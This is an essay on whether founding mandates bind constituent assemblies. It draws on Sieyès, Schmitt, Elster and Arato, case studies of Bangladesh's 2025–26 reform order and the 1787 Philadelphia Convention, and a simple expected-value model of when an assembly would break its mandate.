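# Do Founding Mandates Bind the Assemblies That Write Constitutions?

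## What is a founding mandate, and what can it limit?

A founding mandate is the set of instructions a body receives before it starts to write a constitution or founding treaty. The instructions may cover what the body should write, what it must leave alone, how it votes, when it has to finish and who must approve the result. They appear in acts of parliament, royal summonses, peace agreements and referendum questions. Diplomats write similar instructions when they call a conference to found an international organisation. A government that wanted to fix the purposes of a future international body for artificial intelligence before anyone drafted its charter would have to rely on such a mandate.

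An assembly that receives a mandate goes on to write law that will stand above whoever issued it. A parliament may convene an assembly and set its agenda, and the assembly may then write a constitution that shrinks or abolishes that parliament. The social theorist Jon Elster (1995), in *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process*, summed up the relation in two opposing slogans, "Let the kingmaker beware of the king" and "Let the king beware of the kingmaker", where the king is the assembly and the kingmaker is whoever called it. Elster compared Philadelphia in 1787, France in 1789 and West Germany in 1949, and found that the assembly largely prevailed. He thought this was to be expected in the first two cases, because a country calls an assembly when something is wrong with its regime, and the delegates then have little reason to defer to that regime's instructions. Three cases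 are a small sample, and Elster left out Asia, Africa and Latin America because he felt he knew too little about them. But his reasoning is general, and it implies that a mandate will be weakest where the old order is most discredited.

### The assembly and its makers

A constituent assembly is a body whose task is to write a constitution; some have been called conventions. Constituent power is the authority to make a constitution, which most writers attribute to the people. Constituted powers are the institutions that a constitution creates, such as parliaments, presidents and courts. The distinction goes back to the French revolutionary writer Sieyès, who held that no constituted power could give orders to the constituent power. A founding mandate usually appears in an enabling act, the law that convenes an assembly and states its powers.

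Real bodies do not always fit the first definition. *(S)electing Constitution-Making Bodies in Fragile and Conflict-Affected Settings* (Zulueta-Fülscher and Bisarya, 2018) covers 37 constitution-writing processes that followed violent conflicts between 1991 and 2018. In only eight did voters elect a body with an explicit mandate to write a constitution, and seven of those bodies were also the ordinary legislature. Only Colombia's was elected for that task alone. In six other cases a sitting legislature took on the task after its election, in ten the drafting fell to a body that was at most partly or indirectly elected, and in twelve the executive ran the process. In the remaining case, Bosnia and Herzegovina, the parties to the war negotiated the text with foreign governments. A legislature that doubles as a constituent assembly acts as a constituted power when it passes ordinary laws and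 claims constituent power when it writes the constitution.

Elster points out that most assemblies have two makers, one that decides there will be an assembly and another that picks the delegates. In West Germany, the occupying Western powers decided to have an assembly and the state legislatures picked its delegates. Either maker can issue instructions, and the two may want different things. An instruction that tells an individual delegate how to vote is an imperative mandate. Many delegates came to Versailles in 1789 with imperative mandates from their constituencies, which told them to vote for an absolute royal veto and to insist that the clergy, the nobility and the commoners each vote as a block.

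### Five kinds of limit

The instructions to an assembly as a whole fall into five kinds.

- Subjects: what the assembly may discuss. The Continental Congress, the governing body of the American states, told the Philadelphia convention to propose changes to the existing Articles of Confederation and nothing more.
- Content: what the text must or must not say. Kosovo's drafters had to include a series of minority rights that international mediation had settled beforehand.
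- Procedure: how the assembly takes its decisions. South Africa's final constitution needed two thirds of the assembly.
- Deadline: when the work must end. Nepal's first constituent assembly had two years.
- Route of ratification: who must approve the draft before it takes effect. Kenya's drafters had to win a referendum.

The first two, limits on subjects and limits on content, are easy to confuse. A limit on subjects bars the assembly from a topic, so the old rule on it survives by default, while a limit on content lets the assembly address the topic but dictates all or part of the answer. The agenda is enough to enforce a limit on subjects, but for a limit on content someone has to read the draft and judge whether it matches a principle, often a vague one.

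Conveners can control more than these five. In *Clearing and Strengthening the Channels of Constitution Making*, Elster imagines an all-powerful designer who could set such features as the number of delegates, their qualifications, where they meet, whether they debate in secret and how long the text may be. These choices affect the result without prescribing it. So does electing the delegates, which Ginsburg and Bisarya, in *Constitution Makers on Constitution Making*, count as a separate constraint because members arrive with promises to keep. In practice, Elster writes, assemblies "believe themselves to be omnipotent once they come into being".

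### Upstream and downstream

Elster also sorted limits by their source. Conveners or selectors impose upstream limits before the assembly begins to deliberate. Downstream limits come from whoever must approve the draft afterwards, and later writers extend the term to limits from those who must apply the text. An upstream limit is an instruction, and delegates may ask what would happen if they ignored it. With a downstream limit, delegates who know what the ratifying body will accept have a reason to stay within it, even if nobody has told them to. In France, for example, the king claimed a veto over the constitution as a whole, and it was clear that he would use it on any text that did not give him a veto over laws.

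Elster called the division between upstream and downstream constraints somewhat arbitrary. The conveners usually give the ratifying body its role, so the downstream limit is itself an upstream instruction about ratification. Elster wrote that "a constraint that can be ignored is no constraint," and an assembly can disobey this instruction too.

West Germany is his most instructive case. The occupying powers feared that a strong central government would turn authoritarian again, so they told the drafters to leave most powers with the states. The Allies were to approve the text before it went to a popular referendum. But the Communist seizure of power in Prague in February 1948 created a political climate that gave the drafters room to resist. They argued that a referendum would give Communist propaganda an opening and that a very loose federation would be easy prey. They also exploited divisions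 among the Allies and Britain's wish to stop paying for the occupation. They got ratification by the state legislatures instead of a referendum, and they fended off some of the decentralising instructions, though not all. With troops in the country and a veto over the text, the Allies had about as much power as a convener can hope for, but they still gave ground once creating the new state mattered more to them than their terms.

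The formal description of a downstream limit can also mislead. In Kosovo, Ginsburg and Bisarya found, the elected assembly's formal vote meant little, because the approval that counted was international. Public approval was a formal requirement in only three of their seven cases: Burundi, Ecuador and Kenya. South Africa and Tunisia provided for a referendum only if the assembly could not reach its required majority, which gave the drafters a reason to settle matters themselves. Referendums were more common in the larger set of post-conflict cases, where 25 of the 37 processes held one. But Zulueta-Fülscher and Bisarya note that they were least likely where voters had elected a body specifically to draft the constitution, and that some were controlled exercises meant to make a closed process look more open. Michel (2016), in *Ulysses' bonds*, reached a similarly mixed result by modelling the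 conflict between drafters and citizens over how tightly to constrain future governments. In the model, a mandatory referendum can restrain drafters, but it fails under uncertainty, which is when citizens most need it.

### Three meanings of "bind"

Whether a mandate binds is really three questions, and people who disagree about a case are often answering different ones.

A mandate is valid in law if the legal order in force when the assembly meets makes it an obligation, so that a court would treat a breach as unlawful. Delegates obey it in fact if they do what it requires, whatever their reasons. It is effective if the constitution that comes into force differs from what the delegates would have written without it. Effectiveness is the hardest to establish because it requires guessing what would otherwise have happened. Delaware's delegates, for example, went to Philadelphia with orders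 to insist on an equal vote for every state, but they had asked for those orders themselves and might have insisted on one anyway.

These three do not always go together in practice. Drafters may break their mandate and see the result ratified, as happened after Philadelphia. Others may respect it and see the draft fail, as in Chile in 2023, when voters rejected a text written to principles that the parties had agreed in advance. West Germany falls in between, since its drafters disregarded some instructions and wrote others into a constitution that is still in force. Nepal's first assembly hardly obeyed its two-year deadline, extending its term four times, and it ended without a constitution. A second assembly, working under new rules, completed one in 2015. Ginsburg and Bisarya judge that the original constraints were not airtight but did eventually lead to the first assembly's failure.

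### Four questions to ask of any case

Comparing cases requires knowing who set the limit, what kind of limit it was, who could enforce it, and what happened. Bangladesh, where the argument continues, illustrates what can be learned from each question.

The limits came from an interim government led by Muhammad Yunus, which took over after a mass uprising drove Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina from office in August 2024. It negotiated a list of reforms known as the July Charter, which twenty-four parties signed in October 2025. Haque and Bisarya (2025), in *July Charter and Constitutional Reforms in Bangladesh*, count more than 80 proposals in it, almost 50 of them constitutional, with parties recording dissent on several important ones. In November the president issued an order to give the charter legal force, citing the sovereign will of the people as expressed in the uprising. Voters then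 approved the reforms on 12 February 2026, the day of the general election, with nearly 69 percent in favour, according to Hossain (2026), in *Who has the mandate to change Bangladesh's Constitution*.

The order contained four of the five kinds of limit. According to BSS's *Gazette of "July National Charter (Constitutional Reform) Implementation Order, 2025" issued* (2025), it made 30 of the charter's proposals obligatory for the parties that won the election. The newly elected members of parliament were to sit at the same time as a Constitutional Reform Council, with a quorum of 60, and any amendment needed a majority of all members. The council had 180 working days, and what it adopted would be final without further approval. The order did not limit the subjects the council could consider, since the council could exercise every power to reform the constitution.

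Enforcement was weak because the order depended on the winners taking a second oath, as members of the council, straight after their oath as members of parliament, and the interim government that had issued it was leaving office. The Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP) won a decisive majority, and its members took only the first oath. Allied and independent members did the same, leaving more than two thirds of the council's seats unsworn, so it could not be fully constituted, as Prothom Alo's *Reform implementation process faces complications at the outset* describes. The BNP also had reason to dislike the terms. It had dissented from the plan to fill a new upper house by share of votes, preferring share of seats in the lower house, which would give an election winner the same weight in both chambers.

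Whether the order was binding depends on the sense of "bind". Its legal force is in dispute. The BNP says that constitutional change must go through parliament under Article 142, the existing amendment clause, while an opposition alliance led by the Islamist party Jamaat-e-Islami says the referendum requires the council. DW's *Is Bangladesh backtracking on post-Hasina reforms?* (2026) reports that Home Minister Salahuddin Ahmed called the order "a document of endless deception". The order was plainly not obeyed, since there was no working council and nobody kept to the 180-day timetable. Its effect on the constitution is still undecided. In July 2026 parliament set up a special committee to recommend the amendments needed to implement the charter, and the opposition walked out. *Parliamentary committee targets December for recommendations on constitutional changes* (2026) reports that, as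 of 3 December, the committee hoped to finish its report within the month. The committee has discussed the upper house, judicial independence and the prime minister's powers, all of which the charter covers, but it is also weighing proposals from the BNP's manifesto, including some that the charter does not contain.

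## Can an assembly that speaks for the people be bound in principle?

The recent dispute in Bangladesh over whether a referendum can oblige members of parliament to sit as a reform council continues an argument that began in France in 1789. Some theorists hold that no instruction can bind an assembly acting for the people, which would make a founding mandate only advice. Others see delegates as agents who have only the powers that somebody has given them. This debate over whether a mandate is valid doesn't settle whether delegates will obey it.

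### Sieyès and the judge in his own case

In 1788 the French king agreed to call the Estates-General. By custom, the clergy, the nobility and the Third Estate, which meant everybody else, had one vote each. The two privileged orders, some 200,000 people in a nation of 26 million, could therefore outvote the rest, and the Third Estate wanted each deputy to have a vote instead. The government asked a council of notables, most of them privileged, whether the Third Estate should at least have as many deputies as the other two orders combined. The notables voted against this by 111 to 33.

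In his 1789 pamphlet on the Third Estate, Sieyès argued that the government should have consulted the nation about the constitution. A constitution organises a government, he wrote, and the bodies it creates have only the power the nation delegates to them, so they cannot change the terms of that delegation. When they disagree about the constitution itself, none of them can settle the dispute, because each would be judging its own case, which he called a vicious circle. Only the nation can settle it, and only natural law binds the nation, since no earlier authority could have set conditions for it. Nor can the nation bind itself. "What is a contract with oneself?" he asked, since two parties with the same will can cancel whenever they like. But a nation of millions cannot meet in one place, so it sends extraordinary representatives, who act in its place and are as free of existing forms as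 it would be.

This leaves a convener with very little power over the assembly. Sieyès was content for the king to call it, because the king was best placed to reach everyone, but calling it meant only announcing that the nation needed it and naming a place to meet. The king had no right to decide what the constitution said, so any limit he set for the assembly in advance would carry no authority.

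The point about judging one's own case is hard to answer. If the nobility can veto the removal of its own veto, the veto will survive however unjust it is. The last step of the argument, from the nation to its representatives, is much weaker. Sieyès denied that a nation could bind itself, but in the same passage he accepted that it could bind its members and its agents. He also wrote that the extraordinary representatives needed only special powers, for one purpose and a limited time, rather than the whole of the national will. On a close reading, he freed the assembly from the old institutions and their procedures but gave no reason why the nation could not limit the assembly's task. The French Assembly of 1789 took a broader view of its freedom and began to make laws and abolish institutions before it had finished a constitution.

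An assembly can also be a judge in its own case. Elster found that the parliaments that wrote Poland's constitution of 1921 and France's of 1946 did their best to weaken the executive and strengthen parliament. After 1989 the single-chamber assemblies of Hungary, Slovakia and Bulgaria created single-chamber parliaments, while the two-chamber assemblies of Poland and Romania created two-chamber ones. As an exception to this pattern, most of these assemblies also set up strong constitutional courts. Sieyès himself saw the danger and did not want the people who wrote the constitution to sit in the legislature it created. Yet most assemblies elected to write constitutions after recent conflicts have also served as legislatures. Sieyès was right to object to limits set by interested parties, but his objection gives no reason to trust an assembly that has interests of its own.

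### Schmitt and the unbound decision

The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later collaborated with the Nazi party, took the idea further in *Constitutional Theory* (1928). He argued that a constitution is legitimate because the people have made a sovereign decision about the form of their political existence. On this view, the written clauses get their force from that decision, so no earlier clause can limit it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* notes that modern liberal constitutions name no bearer of sovereign authority, but Schmitt thought that legal theory could not get rid of sovereignty by leaving it out.

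Sieyès had tied the nation's will to elected representatives and majority votes. Schmitt, by contrast, thought the people could express their will without any fixed procedure, even by acclamation. A president with a cheering crowd can therefore use Schmitt's theory against an assembly that hopes to use it against its conveners. Verdugo (2023), in *Is it time to abandon the theory of constituent power?*, observes that Schmitt's version arguably requires a leader who embodies the people. He lists among its users Augusto Pinochet's regime in Chile, which drew on it for the 1980 constitution, and Hugo Chávez in Venezuela.

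Schmitt was right that some constitutions get their force from acceptance after a break, not from any earlier law. But he assumed without argument that somebody can recognise the people's decision when it comes. Without a procedure, no one can check a claim to speak for the people. Later readers disagree about whether democrats can use any of his theory. *Carl Schmitt on the Transformations of the People in Modernity* contrasts Kalyvas, who thinks the idea can be developed towards constitutional democracy, with McCormick and Scheuerman, who associate Schmitt with dictatorship.

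Elster's image of a kingmaker who cannot control the king he has made leads to a similar conclusion with less metaphysics. Elster also suggested that assemblies believe themselves omnipotent because otherwise they would be constituted powers, not a constituent one. This definition does not show that an assembly cannot be bound, because one that accepts limits could be called something else. The claim is more interesting as a prediction about how delegates behave. Elster (2015) put it in causal terms, arguing that once the body meets, everything that happens is endogenous, meaning that the process itself produces it, whatever the conveners wanted.

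### Delegates as agents

American lawyers faced the same claim at home. At the Illinois convention of 1847, a delegate named Onslow Peters said that its members were "what the people of the State would be" if they could all gather in one meeting. In the winter of 1860–61, conventions in the lower South took their states out of the Union on this theory without a popular vote. Partlett (2017), in *The American tradition of constituent power*, reconstructs the reply that lawyers developed from the founding period onwards. The reply borrows from the law of agency, where a principal hires someone to act on his behalf.

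The people are the principal and the assembly is their agent. If the people gave the assembly all their power, it would be sovereign and they would not, so they can give it only a part. It needs only the power to propose a text, and the people keep the power to accept or reject it. Thomas Tudor Tucker, a South Carolina politician, wrote in 1784 that when delegates exceed their powers, their act is no longer the act of their constituents. Just after the Civil War, John Jameson wrote the most influential treatise on conventions to refute the idea that they are sovereign. He held that the people could delegate power only "within prescribed limits, or for a determinate time or purpose". Allen Caperton Braxton later compared a convention to a committee that shareholders appoint to draft by-laws, which has no right to run the company.

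The agency argument also answers the question Schmitt left open. In the 1840s Rhode Island had two rival governments, one set up by an unofficial "people's convention". Daniel Webster, arguing before the Supreme Court against that convention's supporters, said there must be some authentic way of knowing that a body speaks for the whole people. An ordinary law supplies one by calling a convention and providing for a vote count. Without it, he warned, power would go to the strongest.

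Partlett's reconstruction is a persuasive argument against letting assemblies govern, but it does not quite follow that an assembly may only propose a constitution. The people would also remain sovereign if an assembly they authorized enacted a constitution and then dissolved. Jameson's phrase "determinate time" seems to leave room for this. Colombia's 1991 assembly enacted its text without outside ratification, and Colombians kept the power to change it.

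The argument also protects the people more than the mandate. Partlett accepts that a convention may propose changes beyond its terms and that the people can cure the excess by ratifying them, so a limit on subjects or content lasts only until the referendum. Voters usually have to accept or reject the whole draft, so they may approve an excess they dislike to get the rest. It is also somewhat unclear who the principal is, because in practice a legislature writes the terms. American courts have reasoned that people who vote for a convention on the legislature's terms adopt those terms as their own. Without such a vote, the terms come from a constituted power with a stake in the result, and Sieyès's objection applies again.

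Colón-Ríos (2023), in *Sovereign Encounters*, argues that the popular mandate itself can be enforceable. He works within the theory of constituent power but separates that power from sovereignty. In his view, an assembly exercises constituent power as the people's servant, because they cannot all draft a constitution themselves and have asked it to do so. He imagines a referendum that asks voters whether they want an assembly to write a constitution with a single-chamber legislature and a supreme bill of rights. If they say yes, he argues, courts could enforce that mandate against the assembly, just as they enforce the constitution against a legislature. He limits the claim to countries that already have a written constitution.

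This is the best case for a binding limit on content, and the Bangladeshi opposition's claim that the referendum requires a reform council is similar. The case still depends on who wrote the question, usually a government. And if the assembly ignores the answer and voters then ratify its draft, the courts face two contradictory instructions from the same sovereign. Sieyès's remark about contracts with oneself applies, and the later vote should prevail. A popular mandate can therefore bind the delegates without binding the people who gave it.

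Verdugo doubts that attempts to redeem the theory of constituent power are worth the trouble. Countries mostly replace constitutions in a crisis, when fair elections and calm deliberation are hardest to secure. A country that does have those conditions, he argues, doesn't need so radical an idea to justify constitutional change. This seems right as a criticism of the theory's grander uses. It applies less to Colón-Ríos's proposal, because courts are ordinary institutions and enforcing a referendum question is ordinary work for them.

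### Can anyone make law without a prior power to make it?

In *Two Arguments against the Theory of the Constituent Power* (2019), Carlos Bernal, then a justice of Colombia's Constitutional Court, rejects the idea of unlimited power. Drawing on the philosophy of language, he argues that enacting a constitution is a declaration, an utterance that changes the world by being made, as when a registrar pronounces a couple married. A declaration works only if the speaker has the competence to make it, so a passer-by cannot marry the couple by saying the same words. Whoever enacts a constitution must therefore already have a legal power to do so, and the limits of that power are limits on the enactment. Force alone cannot supply the power, because the ability to coerce people does not give them a duty to obey.

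Bernal's argument does not explain where the first competence came from, and so how any legal order starts. He describes the problem himself. An authority is legal only if a legal norm empowers it, and a norm is legal only if a legal authority made it. Theorists posit a constituent power outside the law to break that circle, and Bernal's argument brings the circle back. He also says that a constitution needs social recognition, which comes after enactment, and it is not clear why recognition could not make up for a missing competence.

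His argument works well where the old legal order still operates and everyone accepts it. A convention created by an enabling act can hardly keep the seats and budget the act provides while denying the act's authority. After a revolution, however, his argument assumes that the old order still has authority to confer, which is the point in dispute.

Even where a prior competence exists, it can be broad. Bolivia's 2009 constitution provides for an "original plenipotentiary" assembly to carry out a total reform, and a petition from 20 percent of the electorate can trigger the referendum that convenes it. Venezuela's constitution forbids the existing authorities to obstruct a constituent assembly. An assembly that meets under such clauses has legal competence but few limits on what it may write, so requiring a competence does not guarantee a meaningful mandate.

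Bernal also argues that the power to write a constitution is a power to establish constitutionalism, which sets a minimum: a text counts as a constitution only if it includes the rule of law, the separation of powers, some protection for rights and government by consent. An assembly that produced anything else would not have done its job. This may be a good definition, but it has little practical force. Hungary's Fundamental Law of 2011 took effect, although Verdugo quotes Andrew Arato and Gábor Halmai's verdict that it cannot be regarded as an expression of the democratic constituent power of Hungarian society.

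### Arato's two constitutions

Arato (2012), a political theorist at the New School, proposes a "post-sovereign" process that does without a sovereign assembly in *Conventions, Constituent Assemblies, and Round Tables*. The old regime and the opposition first hold round-table talks and agree on an interim constitution, which sets the rules for free elections and for writing the final text. An elected assembly then drafts the final constitution under those rules, and a court can enforce them, as happened in South Africa. Arato counts at least seven countries where such talks produced the interim arrangements, including Poland, Bulgaria and Nepal.

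No single body in this sequence can claim to be the people. The negotiators have no electoral mandate, so they write only a temporary text. The elected assembly has a mandate but works within a law it did not make. Arato asks the negotiators to make up for their lack of votes by following the principles of inclusion, consensus, publicity, legality and the veil of ignorance, which here means settling the rules before anyone knows who will gain from them.

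Sieyès would have asked why an elected assembly should obey a bargain between unelected men, some of them from the discredited regime. Arato's principles partly answer this. They explain why an outsider might find the bargain fair, but not why a party that has just won a large majority should feel bound by it. The bargain binds most securely while each side can still hurt the other. Arato "reluctantly" concedes something close to this when he writes that the model strictly applies only to transitions from dictatorship in which the new forces are too weak for a revolution. He finds the model difficult to justify where free elections are already possible.

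Arato treats Hungary as a warning. Its round table produced an interim constitution in 1989, but loopholes allowed it to become permanent, and nobody replaced it for two decades. In 2011 the governing party, Fidesz, used the interim constitution's amendment rule to pass a new one, a reform Arato calls legal but illegitimate. The Constitutional Court said for the first time that it could strike down amendments adopted by the wrong procedure, but it declined to review their content. So the interim constitution could still limit the procedure Fidesz used, but it had little control over the content of the new constitution.

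### When would an assembly break its mandate?

None of these arguments shows that an assembly cannot be bound. The people can bind their delegates, and so can a legal order that everybody accepts. The harder case is a mandate from a government or a rival party, whose authority the assembly may sincerely deny. The outcome then depends largely on what the delegates expect to gain.

An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose an assembly values a constitution that breaks its mandate at 10, one that keeps to it at 6, and failure at 0. Suppose also that the draft inside the mandate is sure to pass. If the draft outside the mandate has a chance *p* of surviving, its expected value is 10*p*, which is greater than 6 only when *p* is above 60 percent.

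A court, a referendum or a hostile parliament can change both *p*, the chance that a draft exceeding the mandate passes, and *q*, the chance that an obedient draft passes. Exceeding the mandate is the better choice when 10*p* is greater than 6*q*, that is, when *p* is more than 60 percent of *q*.

| Who can stop the draft | Chance outside the mandate | Chance inside the mandate | Expected values | Better choice |
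|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100% | 100% | 10 against 6 | Exceed |
| A court that strikes down half of all excesses | 50% | 100% | 5 against 6 | Obey |
| Voters who support the mandate | 40% | 90% | 4 against 5.4 | Obey |
| Voters who prefer the excess | 80% | 50% | 8 against 3 | Exceed |
| A parliament that opposes only the excess | 30% | 100% | 3 against 6 | Obey |
| A parliament that opposes any new constitution | 30% | 30% | 3 against 1.8 | Exceed |

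The court in the example considers only whether the draft fits the mandate, so it lowers the disobedient draft's chance of passing and leaves the obedient draft's chance unchanged. Voters judge the content, and they may like a draft better for breaking the rules. A parliament that wants no new constitution makes both drafts unlikely to pass, so the assembly may as well propose what it wants. Weak checks can also deter the assembly in combination. If a disobedient draft has an 80 percent chance with the voters and, independently, a 70 percent chance in parliament, neither check alone would deter the assembly, but the draft's chance of passing both is 56 percent, which is just low enough to deter it.

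The value of failure also matters. If failure leaves a tolerable old constitution in place, worth 4 to the delegates, they will gamble on a disobedient draft that has more than a one-in-three chance of passing, still assuming that the obedient draft is sure to pass. If failure means a return to civil war, worth minus 10, they need a chance above 80 percent.

Shared goals instead narrow the gap between the values delegates place on the two drafts, 10 and 6. If delegates value the obedient draft at 9, they need a 90 percent chance of success before they will risk exceeding the mandate, and if they value the two drafts equally, they have no reason to risk it. If they despise the regime that issued the mandate and value the obedient draft at only 2, a 20 percent chance is enough. This is why Elster expects assemblies to ignore the instructions of a failed regime.

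Delegates' views on constituent power also affect the calculation. Those who believe the mandate is valid law may dislike breaking it regardless of the consequences. If that dislike lowers the value of the disobedient draft by 2, their threshold rises from 60 to 75 percent. Delegates who follow Sieyès have no such objection, so their threshold stays at 60 percent.

The example treats the assembly as one person who knows the odds, and no real assembly is like that. It also treats the odds as fixed. An assembly that can replace a hostile ratifying body with a friendlier one might raise its chance of success from 50 to 80 percent, which would make exceeding its mandate the better choice again. The same is true if it can suspend the court or dissolve the parliament that stands in its way. Elster's kingmaker then loses control, because the assembly has taken over the checks meant to restrain it.

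## Did the Philadelphia Convention of 1787 exceed its mandate?

The delegates who met at Philadelphia in 1787 improved their draft's chances by choosing who would judge it. The law in force let any one of the thirteen states veto a constitutional change, but the delegates proposed that their draft take effect once conventions in nine states had approved it. They also wrote a new constitution, although Congress had asked only for a revision of the old one. Critics have accused them of both breaches ever since. The two accusations rest on different documents, and the one about ratification is much stronger.

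### The instructions

The oldest of these documents was the Articles of Confederation, in force since 1781. Article XIII required Congress to agree to any alteration and the legislature of every state then to confirm it. Two attempts to give Congress an income from import duties had already failed under that rule, each because a single state held out. The Articles did not provide for a convention.

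In September 1786 twelve commissioners from five states met at Annapolis, Maryland, to discuss trade. Too few states had sent anyone, so they wrote a report calling for a larger convention at Philadelphia the following May. In the report, reproduced in the Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *Proceedings and Report of the Commissioners at Annapolis, Md., 11–14 September 1786* (2024), the commissioners admitted that they might "seem to exceed the strict bounds of their appointment" and hoped for "an indulgent construction". They wanted the new convention to devise whatever would make the constitution of the federal government "adequate to the exigencies of the Union". This was a very broad task, but they kept the old route of ratification, which required the agreement of Congress and then of "the Legislatures of every State".

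The state legislatures chose the delegates and gave them commissions that stated their powers. Virginia acted first, and seven states had acted by the time Congress took up the Annapolis report on 21 February 1787.

A committee of Congress had recommended, by a majority of one, that Congress simply endorse the convention. New York's delegates wanted a text that mentioned only amending the Articles, but they lost by four states to three, with two divided. Massachusetts then offered its own version, which Congress amended and passed. The resolution, quoted in the Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *Confederation Congress Calls the Constitutional Convention, 21 February 1787* (2024), declared that "in the opinion of Congress it is expedient" to hold a convention "for the sole and express purpose of revising the Articles of Confederation". The delegates were to report alterations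 that would take effect once Congress agreed to them and the states confirmed them. In the preamble, however, Congress called a convention the most likely way to establish "a firm national government".

### A new constitution instead of a revision

The convention reached a quorum on 25 May. On 30 May it voted by six states to one, with New York divided, that the country ought to have a national government with a supreme legislature, executive and judiciary. Madison recorded in *Wednesday, May 30* that General Charles Cotesworth Pinckney of South Carolina doubted whether Congress's resolution or the delegates' commissions allowed them even to discuss a system built on different principles. Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts seemed to share the doubt.

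In June two delegates used this doubt to argue for a rival plan, which would have kept the existing Congress and given it more powers. John Lansing of New York said that his state would never have sent delegates if it had expected them to discuss a national government. William Paterson of New Jersey said that if the Confederation was radically wrong, the delegates should go home and "obtain larger powers, not assume them ourselves". Madison reports in *Saturday, June 16* that James Wilson of Pennsylvania replied that he was "authorized to conclude nothing, but to be at liberty to propose any thing". Edmund Randolph of Virginia argued instead from necessity. With the republic in danger, he said, it would be treason to the delegates' trust not to propose what they found necessary.

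George Mason of Virginia supported both replies. He said the decision lay with the people, so any lack of power in the convention did not matter. He also said that the American commissioners who negotiated peace with Britain had disregarded Congress's instructions, and the country had honoured them for it. Lansing had already answered Randolph that necessity could excuse a breach only for someone who saw the same danger, which Lansing did not. His motion to leave the power of legislation in Congress lost by six states to four, with Maryland divided, as Madison reported in *Wednesday, June 20*.

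Lansing and his New York colleague Robert Yates went home in early July. They later told their governor that they had left because of the limits on their powers and because they thought one general government could not work over so large a country. Anti-Federalists, who opposed the Constitution, took up the complaint that the convention had exceeded its powers during the ratification debates, and others have repeated it since. Chief Justice Warren Burger said that the framers "didn't pay much attention to any limitations on their mandate". Klarman (2011), a historian of the Constitution at Harvard, called the convention a "technically illegal proceeding".

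Robert Natelson's *Was the Constitutional Convention a "Runaway?"* gives the most precise defence of the Convention. He argues that Congress had no power under the Articles to call or limit a convention, so its resolution was only an opinion and the delegates' powers came from their states. He finds that 48 of the 55 delegates who attended had authority to go beyond amending the Articles. The other seven, four from Massachusetts and three from New York, lacked it because their legislatures had adopted Congress's wording.

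Tansill collected the commissions in *Documents Illustrative of the Formation of the Union of the American States*, so readers can check this count. The table groups the states by what their legislatures told the delegates to do.

| States | Delegates attending | Subject | Whose agreement the plan needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Massachusetts | 7 | Revising the Articles only | Congress and the states |
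| Connecticut | 3 | Congress's limit, followed by broader words | Not stated; report to Congress and the state's assembly |
| Delaware | 5 | Whatever the federal constitution needed, except a change to equal state votes | Congress and the states |
| Virginia, Pennsylvania, Georgia, Maryland, South Carolina, New Hampshire | 30 | Whatever the federal constitution or union needed | Congress and the states |
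| North Carolina | 5 | Whatever would remove the union's defects | The state's own assembly |
| New Jersey | 5 | Trade, other important objects and whatever the federal government needed | Not stated |

Natelson's count holds up fairly well, though Connecticut is a doubtful case. Its legislature cited Congress's limit and sent its delegates to confer "for the purposes mentioned in the said Act of Congress", but it also let them discuss any alterations they thought proper, provided these were republican. If Connecticut's three delegates belong with the seven who had narrower power, 45 of the 55 had the wider power, still a large majority.

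A more serious difficulty is that most legislatures authorised alterations to "the federal constitution". Natelson, citing dictionaries of the period, says that this usually meant the whole political system and not a particular document. But when Nathan Dane, a Massachusetts member of Congress, drafted the February resolution, he wrote "by the federal Constitution of the United States" where the final text has "Articles of Confederation". He was describing the rule for amending the Articles, so he must have meant that document. Delaware's legislature also seems to have expected the Articles to survive in some form, since it told its delegates to leave one clause of the Articles alone. New Hampshire and North Carolina avoided the ambiguity by telling their delegates to find the best way to cure the union's defects. The typical commission was therefore broad but open to dispute, so Lansing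 could cite the commissions in June as proof that the convention could only amend the Articles.

Natelson's view of Congress's resolution is well supported. Teaching American History's *The Two Authorizations of the Constitutional Convention* describes Congress as the official authorising agent and notes that several legislatures were reluctant to act without it. That shows the resolution mattered politically, but not that Congress could give orders to Virginia's delegates, who already had their commissions. Natelson is only half right, however, when he describes the final wording as a watered-down version of New York's motion in the Independence Institute's *The Constitutional Convention Did Not Exceed Its Power*. Massachusetts did weaken the motion by replacing a recommendation with an opinion, but the final wording also included the words "sole and express", which New York's motion had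 not contained.

Modern writers on both sides have a stake in the answer. Natelson supports calling a new federal convention to propose amendments, and Michael Farris, who has written the longest defence of the framers, co-founded a group that campaigns for one. Opponents of a new convention cite 1787 as a warning. The law professors Bruce Ackerman and Neal Katyal hold that the founding was illegal. Farris argues in *Defying conventional wisdom* (2017) that they use this claim to justify later constitutional changes, such as those after the Civil War.

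In *Federalist No. 40*, a newspaper essay written in January 1788 to win ratification in New York, James Madison answered the charge that the convention had exceeded its mandate. He wrote that the convention's powers should, strictly speaking, depend on the commissions the states had given their delegates. Those instructions named an end, a national government adequate to the country's needs, and a means, altering the Articles of Confederation. If the means could not achieve the end, Madison argued, the delegates had to give up one or the other, and a sensible reader would keep the end. He also argued that the new Constitution mostly expanded principles already in the Articles.

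His first argument has some merit, since Congress itself had written of "a firm national government". But it would excuse almost any breach, because every mandate has a purpose, and delegates who may drop their instructions whenever they judge that the purpose requires it are bound only by the purpose. The commissions are better evidence for the defence, because most legislatures had not tied their delegates to the Articles so clearly.

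### Delaware's equal vote

Delaware's legislature gave its delegates an instruction that was much harder to interpret away. Its act, reproduced in the Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *Delaware, 3 February 1787* (2024), let them agree to any alterations except to the clause of the Articles that gave each state one vote in Congress. The delegate George Read was largely responsible for this restriction, according to Concordia University Irvine's *Monday, May 21, 1787*.

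George Read invoked Delaware's instructions almost at once. On 30 May, when the convention was about to replace equal state votes with representation in proportion to population, he reminded the other delegates that Delaware's commission forbade its members to assent and said they might have to leave. Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania said he would regret losing them, but that the change was too fundamental to give up. Madison suggested voting only in committee, to spare Delaware embarrassment, but this did not satisfy Read. The convention postponed the question, although several members thought the instruction could not justify a walkout.

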